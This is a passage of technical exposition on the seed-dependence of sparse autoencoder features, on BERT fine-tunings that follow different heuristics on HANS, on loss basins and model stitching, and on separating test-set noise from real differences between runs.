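Very small dictionaries vary little between seeds. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used an SAE with just 15 latents to sort the sentences in a model's written reasoning into types. They retrained it with five seeds and compared all ten pairs. On average, 14 of the 15 latents matched (93.3%), and the average cosine similarity was 0.886. With so few latents, an SAE probably has to represent the largest differences between sentences, whichever seed it starts from.

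Agreement also depends on k. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs on Pythia-70M at each of three values of k. They called a latent stable if both of the other SAEs contained a match for its decoder vector. After 1 billion tokens, 64% of latents were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. At k = 256, most latents were rarely or never active, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable. A description with 256 active latents is also not very sparse, since the activations at that layer have only 512 dimensions.

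Training on more data makes more latents stable, although the benefit eventually slows. In Lim and colleagues' k = 64 runs, the share of stable latents rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after 1 billion, leaving out latents that matched in only one of the other two SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained for up to 10 billion tokens and found that the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%.

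Reconstruction improves much sooner than agreement does. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on small amounts of data and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The table shows the proportion of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's definition of shared, for two kinds of SAE trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that applies the limit to a batch of tokens as a whole.

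| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

The SAEs trained on 25 million tokens already reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference. Good reconstruction therefore does not reliably predict whether the latents will recur.

These figures may even overstate the agreement between seeds. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show as examples, both features have the same position in their dictionaries. This would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights, so they probably started from the same ones.

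Starting two SAEs from the same weights can greatly increase the share of latents that match. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* also compared SAEs for a model before and after pruning, which removes some of the model's weights. When the SAEs shared a seed and the pruning was light, 50% to 80% of latents matched. With two different seeds, at most 3.9% matched, even on a single unchanged network. Paulo and Belrose suspect that a shared seed also helped another team match latents between neighbouring layers in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that were all trained with one seed.

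### Whether matched latents behave alike

Suvorikova and colleagues proved that, even with perfect reconstruction, latents in two SAEs can have identical decoder vectors and never be active together. The latents can also have exactly proportional activations but perpendicular decoder vectors. So whether latents with similar decoder vectors also have similar activations has to be tested empirically.

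In Pythia-70M, a stable latent and its match in another sparse autoencoder usually have similar activations. Lim and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.90 between the activations of matched latents at both k = 64 and k = 128. For the second-best match, the median correlation was at most 0.03.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, applied a more demanding test to two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. (This is not the Li of the 2015 experiments.) An ablation removes a latent's contribution from a layer and lets the rest of the model run. Li ablated a latent, separately ablated its one-to-one match from another SAE, and measured how far the two resulting changes in the model's output differed:

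ε = Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖²

Here δ is the change caused by ablating the first latent, δ′ is the change caused by ablating its match, and the sums run over a set of images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. A match that changes the output in the same way but half as much barely passes. Li tested 2,560 pairs in each of three settings. Li called a match strong if its encoder and decoder cosines were both above 0.7.

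| Setting | Latents per SAE | Strong matches | Pairs that passed | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 512 | 304 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,338 | 1,057 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 2,016 | 1,790 | 70% |

No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random decoder vectors. No weak match passed in these settings either, so close directions seem to be necessary. But they aren't sufficient, since 41% of the strong matches failed in the first setting and 11% in the last.

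The usual threshold of 0.7 is simply too low for this test. At the layer where the ablation takes place, the equivalent error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two latents' activations and r is the ratio of their strengths. Even if the latents are active on exactly the same inputs (ρ = 1), a decoder cosine of 0.7 leaves an error of at least 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. The cosine has to reach about 0.87 before the error can fall to 0.25. This formula applies before the later layers have run, but it predicted the final result correctly for about 99% of pairs.

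A latent without a good match might still correspond to several latents in the other SAE. To test this, Li approximated each latent's contribution with a fitted weighted sum of all the second SAE's contributions, and ablated that sum instead. Each setting had between 544 and 2,048 weak matches, and this rescued at most 11 of them. Even if two SAEs cover the same subspace, one may not be able to reproduce the effect of a particular latent in the other.

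### Competing explanations

Ghosh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, SAEs trained on part of the data and on all of it converge on the same latents as the amount of data grows. The SAEs must have the same objective, the data must be representative, training must get close to the best possible solution, and that solution must be unique apart from the order of the latents. The main explanations for disagreement between SAEs differ over which of the last two conditions fails.

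Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the training process. The SAE's loss has many local optima, which are solutions that no small change can improve, and the starting weights influence which one a run reaches. But different runs can reconstruct activations almost equally well. Li's five SAEs for DINOv2 layer 6 each left 10.4% to 10.5% of the variance unexplained, although only 12% of their matched pairs passed the ablation test. If these are different local optima, reconstruction error gives little reason to prefer one to another.

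There may also be more than one best solution. Suppose a dictionary contains three latents in one plane, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two, or 1.41 times the third. If k is at least 2, the SAE can use either description. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea with artificial data made from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from every seed, while the latents for the 20 had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25.

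Song and colleagues use a theorem about when this ambiguity can't arise. A dictionary satisfies the spark condition if no two different combinations of up to k latents give the same activation. The three latents above violate this condition. By this theorem, if two dictionaries of the same size both satisfy the condition and perfectly reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of examples, they are identical except for the order and scale of their latents.

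The theorem's guarantee requires k × C(F, k)² examples, where F is the number of latents and C(F, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For 16 latents and k = 3, that is 940,800 examples. Song and colleagues came close to recovering a dictionary of that size from 50,000 examples, so the guarantee requires more examples than necessary. Still, for the GPT-2 SAEs the required number would have over 360 digits, and those SAEs don't reconstruct activations perfectly.

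TopK also did better on their artificial data, scoring 0.97 for recovering the true directions, against 0.63 for a ReLU SAE. But on real language models, Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more consistent, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. TopK had the correct value of k in the artificial test, but nobody knows that value for a real model.

Lim and colleagues found that latents in crowded regions of a dictionary are more stable, which counts against the idea that SAEs divide a shared region arbitrarily. They measured crowding as the average cosine between a latent's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They had expected crowded latents to be less stable, because a crowded region leaves more room to choose different directions. But a random stable latent was more crowded than a random unstable one 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Perhaps SAEs reliably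 learn several latents for important concepts, while some isolated latents are accidents of the starting weights. Ambiguity can still explain some unstable latents, and Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it explains them all.

There may not even be a unique list of features to find. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the decoder vectors of other SAEs. They found that latents from a large dictionary often break down into combinations of latents from a smaller one, so the larger dictionary doesn't consist of indivisible features. They suggest that researchers choose a dictionary size to suit the task.

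Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the opposite view in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume a model builds each representation from a few indivisible features, and they prove that under certain conditions, larger dictionaries recover more of these features, starting with the most common. Many latents in a small dictionary should then reappear in every larger one. In two models that turn text into vectors, about 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072.

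Peng and colleagues also describe a latent in a small dictionary that responds both to mathematical transformations and to the Transformers films. They broke it down into separate latents from the largest dictionary. Leask and colleagues had done the reverse, breaking down latents from a large dictionary into latents from a small one. Being able to write one latent in terms of others therefore doesn't show which of them are basic.

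The 70% figure makes it unlikely that dictionaries are wholly arbitrary, but the other 30% of directions did not have a match at every size. Common features were more likely to persist, just as frequently active latents were more likely to recur in GPT-2. The evidence fits the view that SAEs reliably find many common features but have several roughly equally good ways to describe the rest.

### Remedies and their costs

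The simplest remedy is to choose a different kind of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several kinds on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. Of those in the table, JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
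| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |

The ReLU SAE has almost no unstable latents, but it leaves 16.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8% for TopK with a similar number of active latents. JumpReLU seems to offer a better tradeoff. It has about a third as many unstable latents as TopK, and its explained variance is less than one percentage point lower.

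Instability fell when the error measure was changed to give more weight to directions in which the activations vary little, but reconstruction became much worse.

A third approach combines several runs into a seed-robust dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probabilities. They then trained the new dictionary briefly on about 2 million tokens. It had far fewer unstable latents than an ordinary TopK SAE and nearly the same explained variance. Automatic explanations of its latents scored higher (0.850 against 0.818), but it did slightly worse on two tests of targeted changes to a model's behaviour.

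The main drawback is having to train several SAEs, though a modest number is enough. The method also discards latents that seldom recur, some of which may represent real features, since some orphans are interpretable. During the brief final training, some of the selected latents became less likely to reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions can still help reconstruction.

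Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, replace the encoder. An ordinary SAE calculates z in a single step, which doesn't always find the best combination of latents. Their method searches for a good combination separately for each input, which takes more computation. Across four image and language settings, its dictionaries were 17.6% more consistent between seeds than the average of six kinds of SAE, and its values of z were 35.9% more consistent.

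Researchers who only want to know which latents to trust may not need a second SAE. Lim and colleagues predicted stability from six statistics of a single run, including crowding and activation frequency. Their predictor ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 87% of the time. Trained on Pythia-70M, it worked almost as well on Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. On GPT-2 it did worse than guessing until they rescaled the statistics for that model, which raised its accuracy to 77%.

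### SAEs from differently seeded networks

Researchers comparing SAEs from two separately trained networks have to compare when the latents are active, because the decoder vectors lie in different spaces. Suvorikova and colleagues cite one such study, in which Longon, Klindt and Khosla applied soft matching to SAE latents from differently seeded networks. Its title, *Superposition Disentanglement of Neural Representations Reveals Hidden Alignment*, suggests that the networks had more in common than their individual units showed. That would support the idea that comparing networks neuron by neuron misses some shared features because of superposition.

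When SAEs trained on two networks are compared, a latent with no match may reflect a difference between the networks or only a difference between the SAEs. Training two SAEs on each network would show how much SAEs differ even when the network is the same.

*PhysSAE* (2026) varied both the network seed and the SAE seed for small networks that solve physics equations. It trained three SAEs on each network, and their latents matched poorly, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.35. But a measure of how localised the causal effects were stayed stable across networks trained from different seeds. An overall property of the dictionaries can therefore recur across networks even when SAEs trained on the same network don't share individual latents.

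## How identically fine-tuned BERT models came to follow different rules

Researchers can also compare networks by first finding inputs on which differently seeded runs disagree, then looking for the internal difference responsible. The best-known example involves BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. A hundred copies of BERT, fine-tuned on the same data, scored almost the same on a standard test but very differently on simple sentences about doctors and lawyers.

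### A task that word matching nearly solves

The copies learned natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis (implies that it is true), contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the pair is neutral. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". A premise that someone lives in a town and a hypothesis that they own a house there are a neutral pair.

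*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced the training data, known as MNLI. It has about 433,000 sentence pairs, of which 392,702 are for training. The premises come from ten kinds of English text, including travel guides and telephone calls. For each premise, a paid worker wrote one sentence that had to be true, one that might be true and one that had to be false.

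This method left a shortcut in the data, which is to predict entailment whenever the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) counted 2,158 such training pairs in which the premise entails the hypothesis and 261 in which it does not. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a network could handle these with a second shortcut. At most one training example in 1,500 therefore trains a network not to rely on word matching.

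McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a test called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to detect three such shortcuts, which they call heuristics:

- **Lexical overlap:** the premise entails any sentence made from its words. This fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".
- **Subsequence:** the premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
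- **Constituent:** the premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

HANS has ten sentence patterns for each heuristic, five where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. A program generated 1,000 pairs from each pattern by filling in different words, for 30,000 in total. HANS counts "contradiction" and "neutral" as a single answer, non-entailment, so random guessing would score 50%. A network that relies entirely on word matching would mislabel every pair like the doctor-and-lawyer example above.

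The one BERT model tested in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, and 39% on pairs with "and", such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" paired with "The actor saw the doctor". With only one run, nobody could tell whether these scores were typical of BERT or specific to that seed.

### One hundred fine-tunings

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, starting each run from the same pretrained weights. They added a classifier, a small final layer that turns BERT's activations into a score for each of the three labels. The runs differed only in the classifier's random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Each run went through the training set three times and updated both BERT's weights and the classifier's.

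On 9,815 new MNLI examples, the runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 examples and wrong on 526, a few of which are arguably mislabeled. The runs split evenly on only eight examples.

The runs were much less alike on HANS. The table shows accuracy on eight patterns for which the correct answer is non-entailment.

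| Premise → hypothesis | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists → The artists saw the manager | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised → The author saw the judge | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge → The athlete saw the judge | 12% | 45% | 72% |
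| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor → The senators ran | 14% | 41% | 70% |
| The student was stopped by the doctor → The student stopped the doctor | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| The managers heard the secretary resigned → The managers heard the secretary | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author → The athletes saw the author | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The earlier score of 0% on swapped subjects and objects was therefore partly a matter of chance, since another seed could have given 66%.

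Accuracy on the last three patterns hardly varied, because every run got nearly all of the pairs wrong. The runs also agreed on most patterns where the correct answer is entailment. Their scores there were mostly above 90% and never below 72%.

All 100 models mostly ignored who did what to whom in passive sentences, including the models that did best on swapped subjects and objects. Every run recognised at least 99% of the true entailments, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" entailing "The tourists supported the authors". But every run also answered "entailment" for at least 96% of the pairs where the entailment was false. Across all five lexical-overlap patterns where the heuristic fails, the average score was 28% and the best was 55%. No run learned a general rule for telling subjects from objects, but the runs differed in how often they departed from word matching and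 on which kinds of sentence.

Researchers had seen similar variation before, but on artificial tasks. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which 50 runs on a symbol-replacement task all scored above 99% on familiar data but ranged from almost 0% to over 90% on one unfamiliar set. Their BERT experiment showed that this can also happen with ordinary language data that nobody had designed to be ambiguous.

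*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* suggested that the training loss has many local minima that a run is equally likely to reach, so small random differences determine where it ends up. The paper proposed using networks with stronger built-in biases toward certain solutions, or training data that covers more grammatical constructions. It also predicted even more variation if the pretraining were repeated, and the MultiBERTs project later made it possible to test this.

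### Straight lines between trained models

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for these separate minima using the same 100 models. They took pairs of models with weights θ_A and θ_B and mixed the weights in different proportions:

θ(α) = α θ_A + (1 − α) θ_B

As α goes from 0 to 1, θ(α) moves in a straight line from model B to model A. At α = ½, each weight is the average of the corresponding weights in the two models. Differences in unit order are unlikely to spoil the average, because the models started from the same pretrained BERT. When Juneja and colleagues ran an algorithm to align the units, it left them all in place.

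They first compared the five models that did best on the lexical-overlap pairs where the heuristic fails with the five that did worst. The MNLI loss stayed low along the straight line in weight space between two models from the same group, but it rose in the middle of the line between a good model and a bad one. The two groups therefore seemed to occupy separate loss basins, regions of weight space where a straight line can join trained networks without a rise in loss.

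An existing measure, barrier height, gives the largest amount by which the loss L rises above a straight line drawn between the losses of the two models:

BH(θ_A, θ_B) = max over α of [ L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B) ]

This can miss a bump in the middle of a dip. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points along the line is 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5. The loss never rises above 0.5, so the barrier height is 0, although a bump of 0.1 separates the two low points. Juneja and colleagues therefore defined the convexity gap as the greatest barrier height on any section of the line:

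CG(θ_A, θ_B) = max over β and γ of BH( θ(β), θ(γ) )

Here β and γ, both between 0 and 1, mark the ends of the section. In the example, the section between the two low points gives a convexity gap of 0.1.

Juneja and colleagues measured the gap for every pair of the 100 models, using 512 MNLI examples and mixing the weights in steps of one tenth. They used the gaps as distances to sort the models into two clusters, without using HANS. On the lexical-overlap pairs where the heuristic fails, the larger cluster of 88 models averaged 30.1% and the smaller cluster of 12 averaged 9.6%. A model's position relative to the two clusters predicted its score much better than sharpness did. Sharpness measures how steeply the loss rises around a model, and researchers have often linked it to generalization.

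### What rules the two basins correspond to

Juneja and colleagues describe models in the larger basin as aware of syntax and models in the smaller one as treating a sentence as an unordered bag of words. Part of their evidence is that models that did well on the pairs where the constituent heuristic fails tended to be in the smaller basin and to do worse on MNLI and most other tests. Juneja and colleagues conjecture that these models avoided the heuristic because they had not learned to recognise constituents. On this account, the models in the larger basin have learned more grammar but use it to apply another faulty rule.

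Pure word matching can't fully explain the smaller basin, though. The premise "If the artist slept, the actor ran" contains every word of the hypothesis "The artist slept", so a model that only matched words would get this pair wrong too. Perhaps these models also respond to single words such as "if" and "unless", which a bag-of-words model could do.

The split between basins also accounts for only part of the variation on HANS. Within the larger basin, scores on the failing lexical-overlap pairs have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, compared with 12 for all 100 models. The sizes, averages and spreads of the two clusters imply that basin membership explains about 29% of the variance, so most of the variation is between models in the same basin. A model's exact position relative to the two clusters predicts HANS accuracy better than membership alone. Its correlation with that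 accuracy was about 0.65 in absolute value even when Juneja and colleagues halved the number of examples used to measure the gaps.

Average MNLI accuracy also differs slightly, at 84.4% in the larger basin and 83.9% in the smaller one. The smaller basin could therefore contain somewhat worse models, rather than equally good models with a different rule. Juneja and colleagues argue against this because the clusters overlap less on HANS than on MNLI, and because models that do better on the constituent pairs tend to have lower MNLI accuracy. They acknowledge that they used the same MNLI examples to measure accuracy and to find the clusters, which makes the MNLI difference harder to interpret.

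They repeated the experiment with 100 BERT models fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases, using about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora. They then tested the models on PAWS, an unfamiliar set of questions whose words have been rearranged, often changing the meaning. The models again formed two clusters. The larger one did slightly better on PAWS, scoring 0.436 against 0.424 on F1, which balances missed paraphrases against false alarms. Relative to the spread within the larger cluster, the clusters differed much more on ordinary Quora questions (7 standard deviations) than on PAWS (2.4). This is good evidence that separate basins also occur outside MNLI, but weaker evidence that they correspond to different rules about word order.

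On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, 47 of 48 models were in one basin. The remaining model did best on sentences from unfamiliar sources, but a single outlier is weak evidence.

### How basins trap runs

Juneja and colleagues tested whether runs in the smaller basin just needed more training to reach the larger one. They measured the gaps between the paraphrase models at three stages of fine-tuning. Some models near the boundary of the smaller cluster drifted towards the larger one, but models near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre, so further training separated the clusters more clearly. If this holds for other tasks, researchers could predict a run's final rule before it finishes training.

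Although the basins trap training runs, Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths between the two MNLI basins along which the loss stayed almost constant. Models along these paths did poorly on the lexical-overlap pairs, so a great many models that rely on word matching can have low MNLI loss.

### Joining the bottom of one model to the top of another

Loss basins don't show which part of a network causes the difference. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for that part by stitching models together. They attached the upper layers of one BERT model to the lower layers of another and measured the combined model's accuracy on MNLI. If the upper layers can use what the other model's lower layers produce, accuracy should stay high. Researchers often train a small connecting layer when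 stitching models, but these models share a starting point, so Brown and colleagues could join them directly.

The experiment used the ten best and ten worst of the 100 models on the lexical-overlap pairs, which gives 190 pairs of models. Joining two models from the same group barely reduced accuracy at any depth. Joining a good model to a bad one was also harmless in the early layers, but accuracy dropped significantly when more than 75% of the layers came from the model supplying the lower layers. These BERT models have 12 layers, so the incompatibility appears only in roughly the last three.

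Brown and colleagues also compared the models' activations directly, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). For two layers, this measure is

CKA = ‖C_fg‖² / ( ‖C_ff‖ ‖C_gg‖ )

where C_fg is the table of covariances between the units of one layer and those of the other, C_ff and C_gg are the corresponding tables within each layer, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA ignores rotations and ranges from 0 to 1. It too showed the good and bad groups diverging in the late layers. Both methods used only MNLI sentences, so the internal difference is detectable even on inputs where the models nearly always agree.

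The early layers still contain some trace of the difference. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tested whether distances between the representations of BERT models fine-tuned with different seeds correlate with differences in their accuracy on the failing lexical-overlap pairs. In the first five layers, the rank correlation was between 0.36 and 0.58, depending on the layer and the distance measure. Small differences in early layers can evidently reflect how a model will behave while leaving the activations usable by another model's later layers.

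Such comparisons predict behaviour only roughly. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) introduced a similarity measure that outperformed three older ones on a harder benchmark, which also varies the pretraining seed. Even so, the measure's highest correlation there with accuracy on unfamiliar examples was only 0.41.

### Real differences and test-set noise

Two equally good networks will usually score differently on a finite test set, because each happens to make a few more or fewer mistakes on the examples in it. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, worked out how to separate this noise from real differences between runs.

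Suppose a share εᵢ of all runs get example i wrong. If a mistake on one example makes a mistake on another no more or less likely, the test score behaves like the average of n independent, biased coin flips. Its variance between runs is then

V_noise = (1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

Any variance beyond this means that some runs are really better than others on that kind of data. Jordan proved that the variance of the runs' true accuracy, over all the data that the test set represents, can be estimated without bias as

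V_real = n/(n − 1) × (V_observed − V_noise)

For ordinary image classifiers, almost all of the variation in test accuracy between runs is noise. Jordan trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.149 percentage points, but that of true accuracy was only about 0.033. In one pair of images, 36.2% of runs classified the first correctly and 60.7% the second. If mistakes were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. When Jordan split the test set in two, the best quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so choosing the seed with the best test score would gain almost nothing.

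True accuracy varied more between runs on unfamiliar images. Across 1,000 runs trained on ImageNet photographs, its standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object.

Jordan did not test HANS, but noise can't explain the BERT results. Each HANS pattern has 1,000 examples. Even if every example were a fair coin flip, which gives the most noise, the standard deviation would be only 1.6 points. The actual standard deviation for swapped subjects and objects is 17 points, so noise accounts for less than 1% of the variance.

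Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, had already made a similar calculation for ten BERT runs. They write Cᵢ = 1 if a run gets example i right and 0 otherwise, and split the variance of accuracy into two parts:

Var(accuracy) = (1/n²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/n²) Σ_{i<j} Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

The first part is Jordan's noise term. The second measures how much the answers to different examples change together. The table gives the square root of each part, in percentage points.

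| Test | Total | Independent part | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |

Squaring these figures shows that independent mistakes make up more than half of the variance on MNLI but about 0.4% on HANS. (The HANS total is smaller than the spreads given earlier because it averages over all 30 patterns, many of which hardly vary.)

The shared part is large because HANS examples come from templates, so a run that gets one swapped pair right will probably get many others right too. This is expected if runs follow different rules, but it also makes the 30,000 examples behave more like 30 questions. The differences on these sentence patterns are real, but HANS measures a model's general grasp of grammar less precisely than its size suggests. Zhou and colleagues found that tests made from naturally occurring text usually had a smaller shared part.

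They also found that scores on such tests fluctuate within a single run. On a test of reasoning about numbers, accuracy could change dramatically from one saved version of a model to the next, while MNLI accuracy stayed steady. Part of the difference between finished models may therefore depend on when training stopped. To check this, they used 80% of HANS to choose the best saved version from each run, then tested those versions on the remaining 20%. Average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 64.3%, but most of the variation between runs remained, with the standard deviation falling only from 1.57 to 1.51 points.

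### Different features or a different threshold

The models may also have learned the same features and differed only in how readily they label a pair "entailment". Suppose two models both give a score of 0.9 to true entailments and 0.6 to pairs with subject and object swapped. If the first labels pairs "entailment" above 0.5 and the second above 0.7, the first gets every swapped pair wrong and the second gets every one right, although both distinguish the two kinds of pair equally well. In BERT's classifier, adding a constant to the entailment score has the same effect as moving this threshold.

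Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Juneja and colleagues found that, for each heuristic, models that did better on examples where the heuristic fails tended to do worse on examples where it succeeds. A shift in the threshold would produce this trade-off.

But models that did well on the constituent pairs tended to be in the basin that did badly on lexical overlap. A single shift toward answering "entailment" less often can't be the whole explanation, because it should improve a model's results on all the failing pairs, whichever heuristic they target.

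A difference in threshold alone also does not easily explain the barriers between basins. If two models had identical features and differed only in the final classifier, the training loss along the straight path between them could not rise above the line joining their two losses, because with fixed features this loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the classifier's weights. Stitching a good model to a bad one also reduced accuracy, whereas swapping the layers below the final threshold would do no harm if only that threshold differed.

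The way HANS combines "contradiction" and "neutral" probably doesn't matter much either. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* reports that adding the probabilities of the two labels, instead of taking the highest-scoring label, hardly changed the results, because the models nearly always gave one label more than half of the probability. But this doesn't show that the models were far from their thresholds.

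The evidence against the threshold explanation is therefore good for models in different basins but much weaker for models in the same basin, which account for most of the variation. It is weaker there because no large barriers separate the models and stitching within the good group was harmless. McCoy and colleagues released the weights of all 100 models, so one could test the explanation directly by measuring how often each model scores a true entailment above a false one, which does not depend on the threshold.

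Models that differ internally may still contain the same features. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* cites evidence that the pretrained BERT handles subject-verb agreement well, which requires telling a verb's subject from its object. All 100 runs started with that ability. Some may have lost it during fine-tuning, or kept it without using it to judge entailment.

### Larger models and later methods

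These experiments used a model from 2018, fine-tuned in a way that was standard at the time. Larger models of the same period were no more stable. Zhou and colleagues found that, after adjusting for the size of the test sets, scores for the BERT model used above varied 11 times as much on HANS as on MNLI. The ratio was 18 for a larger BERT and 10 for the larger version of RoBERTa, which has nearly the same design as BERT but was pretrained on much more data.

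Fine-tuning on MNLI does not always produce separate basins, which seem to depend on the details of training. When Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, it did significantly better than BERT on the lexical-overlap pairs, and its runs did not form clear clusters, although the barriers between them were about as high. With BERT, training the classifier alone before adjusting the other weights greatly reduced the barriers and removed most of the clustering.

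*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) fine-tuned the larger RoBERTa with five seeds on each of 13 tasks, none of them MNLI. Two runs gave the same answer to 94.8% of yes-or-no questions in one dataset, but to only 71.8% of examples in a small natural language inference dataset. Individual answers therefore still depend on the seed. The tests do not show whether the runs follow different rules, because they all used familiar kinds of data.

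Researchers still use MNLI and HANS to study much larger models. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025), for example, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MNLI and used HANS to measure its reliance on the three heuristics. Like BERT, Llama 2 was given a new classifier, but many researchers now phrase the task as text for the model to complete. According to *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), studies using this approach have found strong performance on unfamiliar data, though they are not directly comparable with studies that add a randomly initialized classifier. The 100 BERT models differed in the classifier's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Text completion removes the first difference, but the order can still vary.

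## What changes when language-model pretraining is repeated

All 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned began with the same pretrained weights, so they had already learned the same things from general text. If researchers repeat the pretraining from a new seed, each run learns the language from scratch. This gives the runs many more chances to develop different features, but it takes far more computation than fine-tuning.

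### The cost of a second run

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) introduced *Pythia*, a family of language models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, for research on how models develop during training. They decided against training each model from several seeds because 25 seeds would have cost about 10 million dollars.

The largest models account for most of that computing time. One run took 510 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) at 70 million weights, 1,030 at 160 million, 2,540 at 410 million and 72,300 at 12 billion. At those rates, nine more runs at each of the three smaller sizes would take about 36,700 GPU-hours, roughly half as much as one more run at 12 billion.

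Public collections of repeated runs therefore consist of small models. Gurnee and colleagues looked for universal neurons in one such collection, a set of GPT-2 models. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, released 25 new copies of BERT. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added nine runs to the original run at each of five Pythia sizes. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten much larger models but had not made them public when PolyPythias appeared.

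| Collection | Weights per model | Runs | What differs between runs | Intermediate versions saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | Same as BERT-Base | 25 | Starting weights and data order | 28 for each of five runs |
| PolyPythias | 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million | 10 per size | Starting weights and data order | 153 per run |
| Madaan and colleagues | 7 billion | 10 | Starting weights only | 20 per run |

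### Equal accuracy and unequal bias in the MultiBERTs

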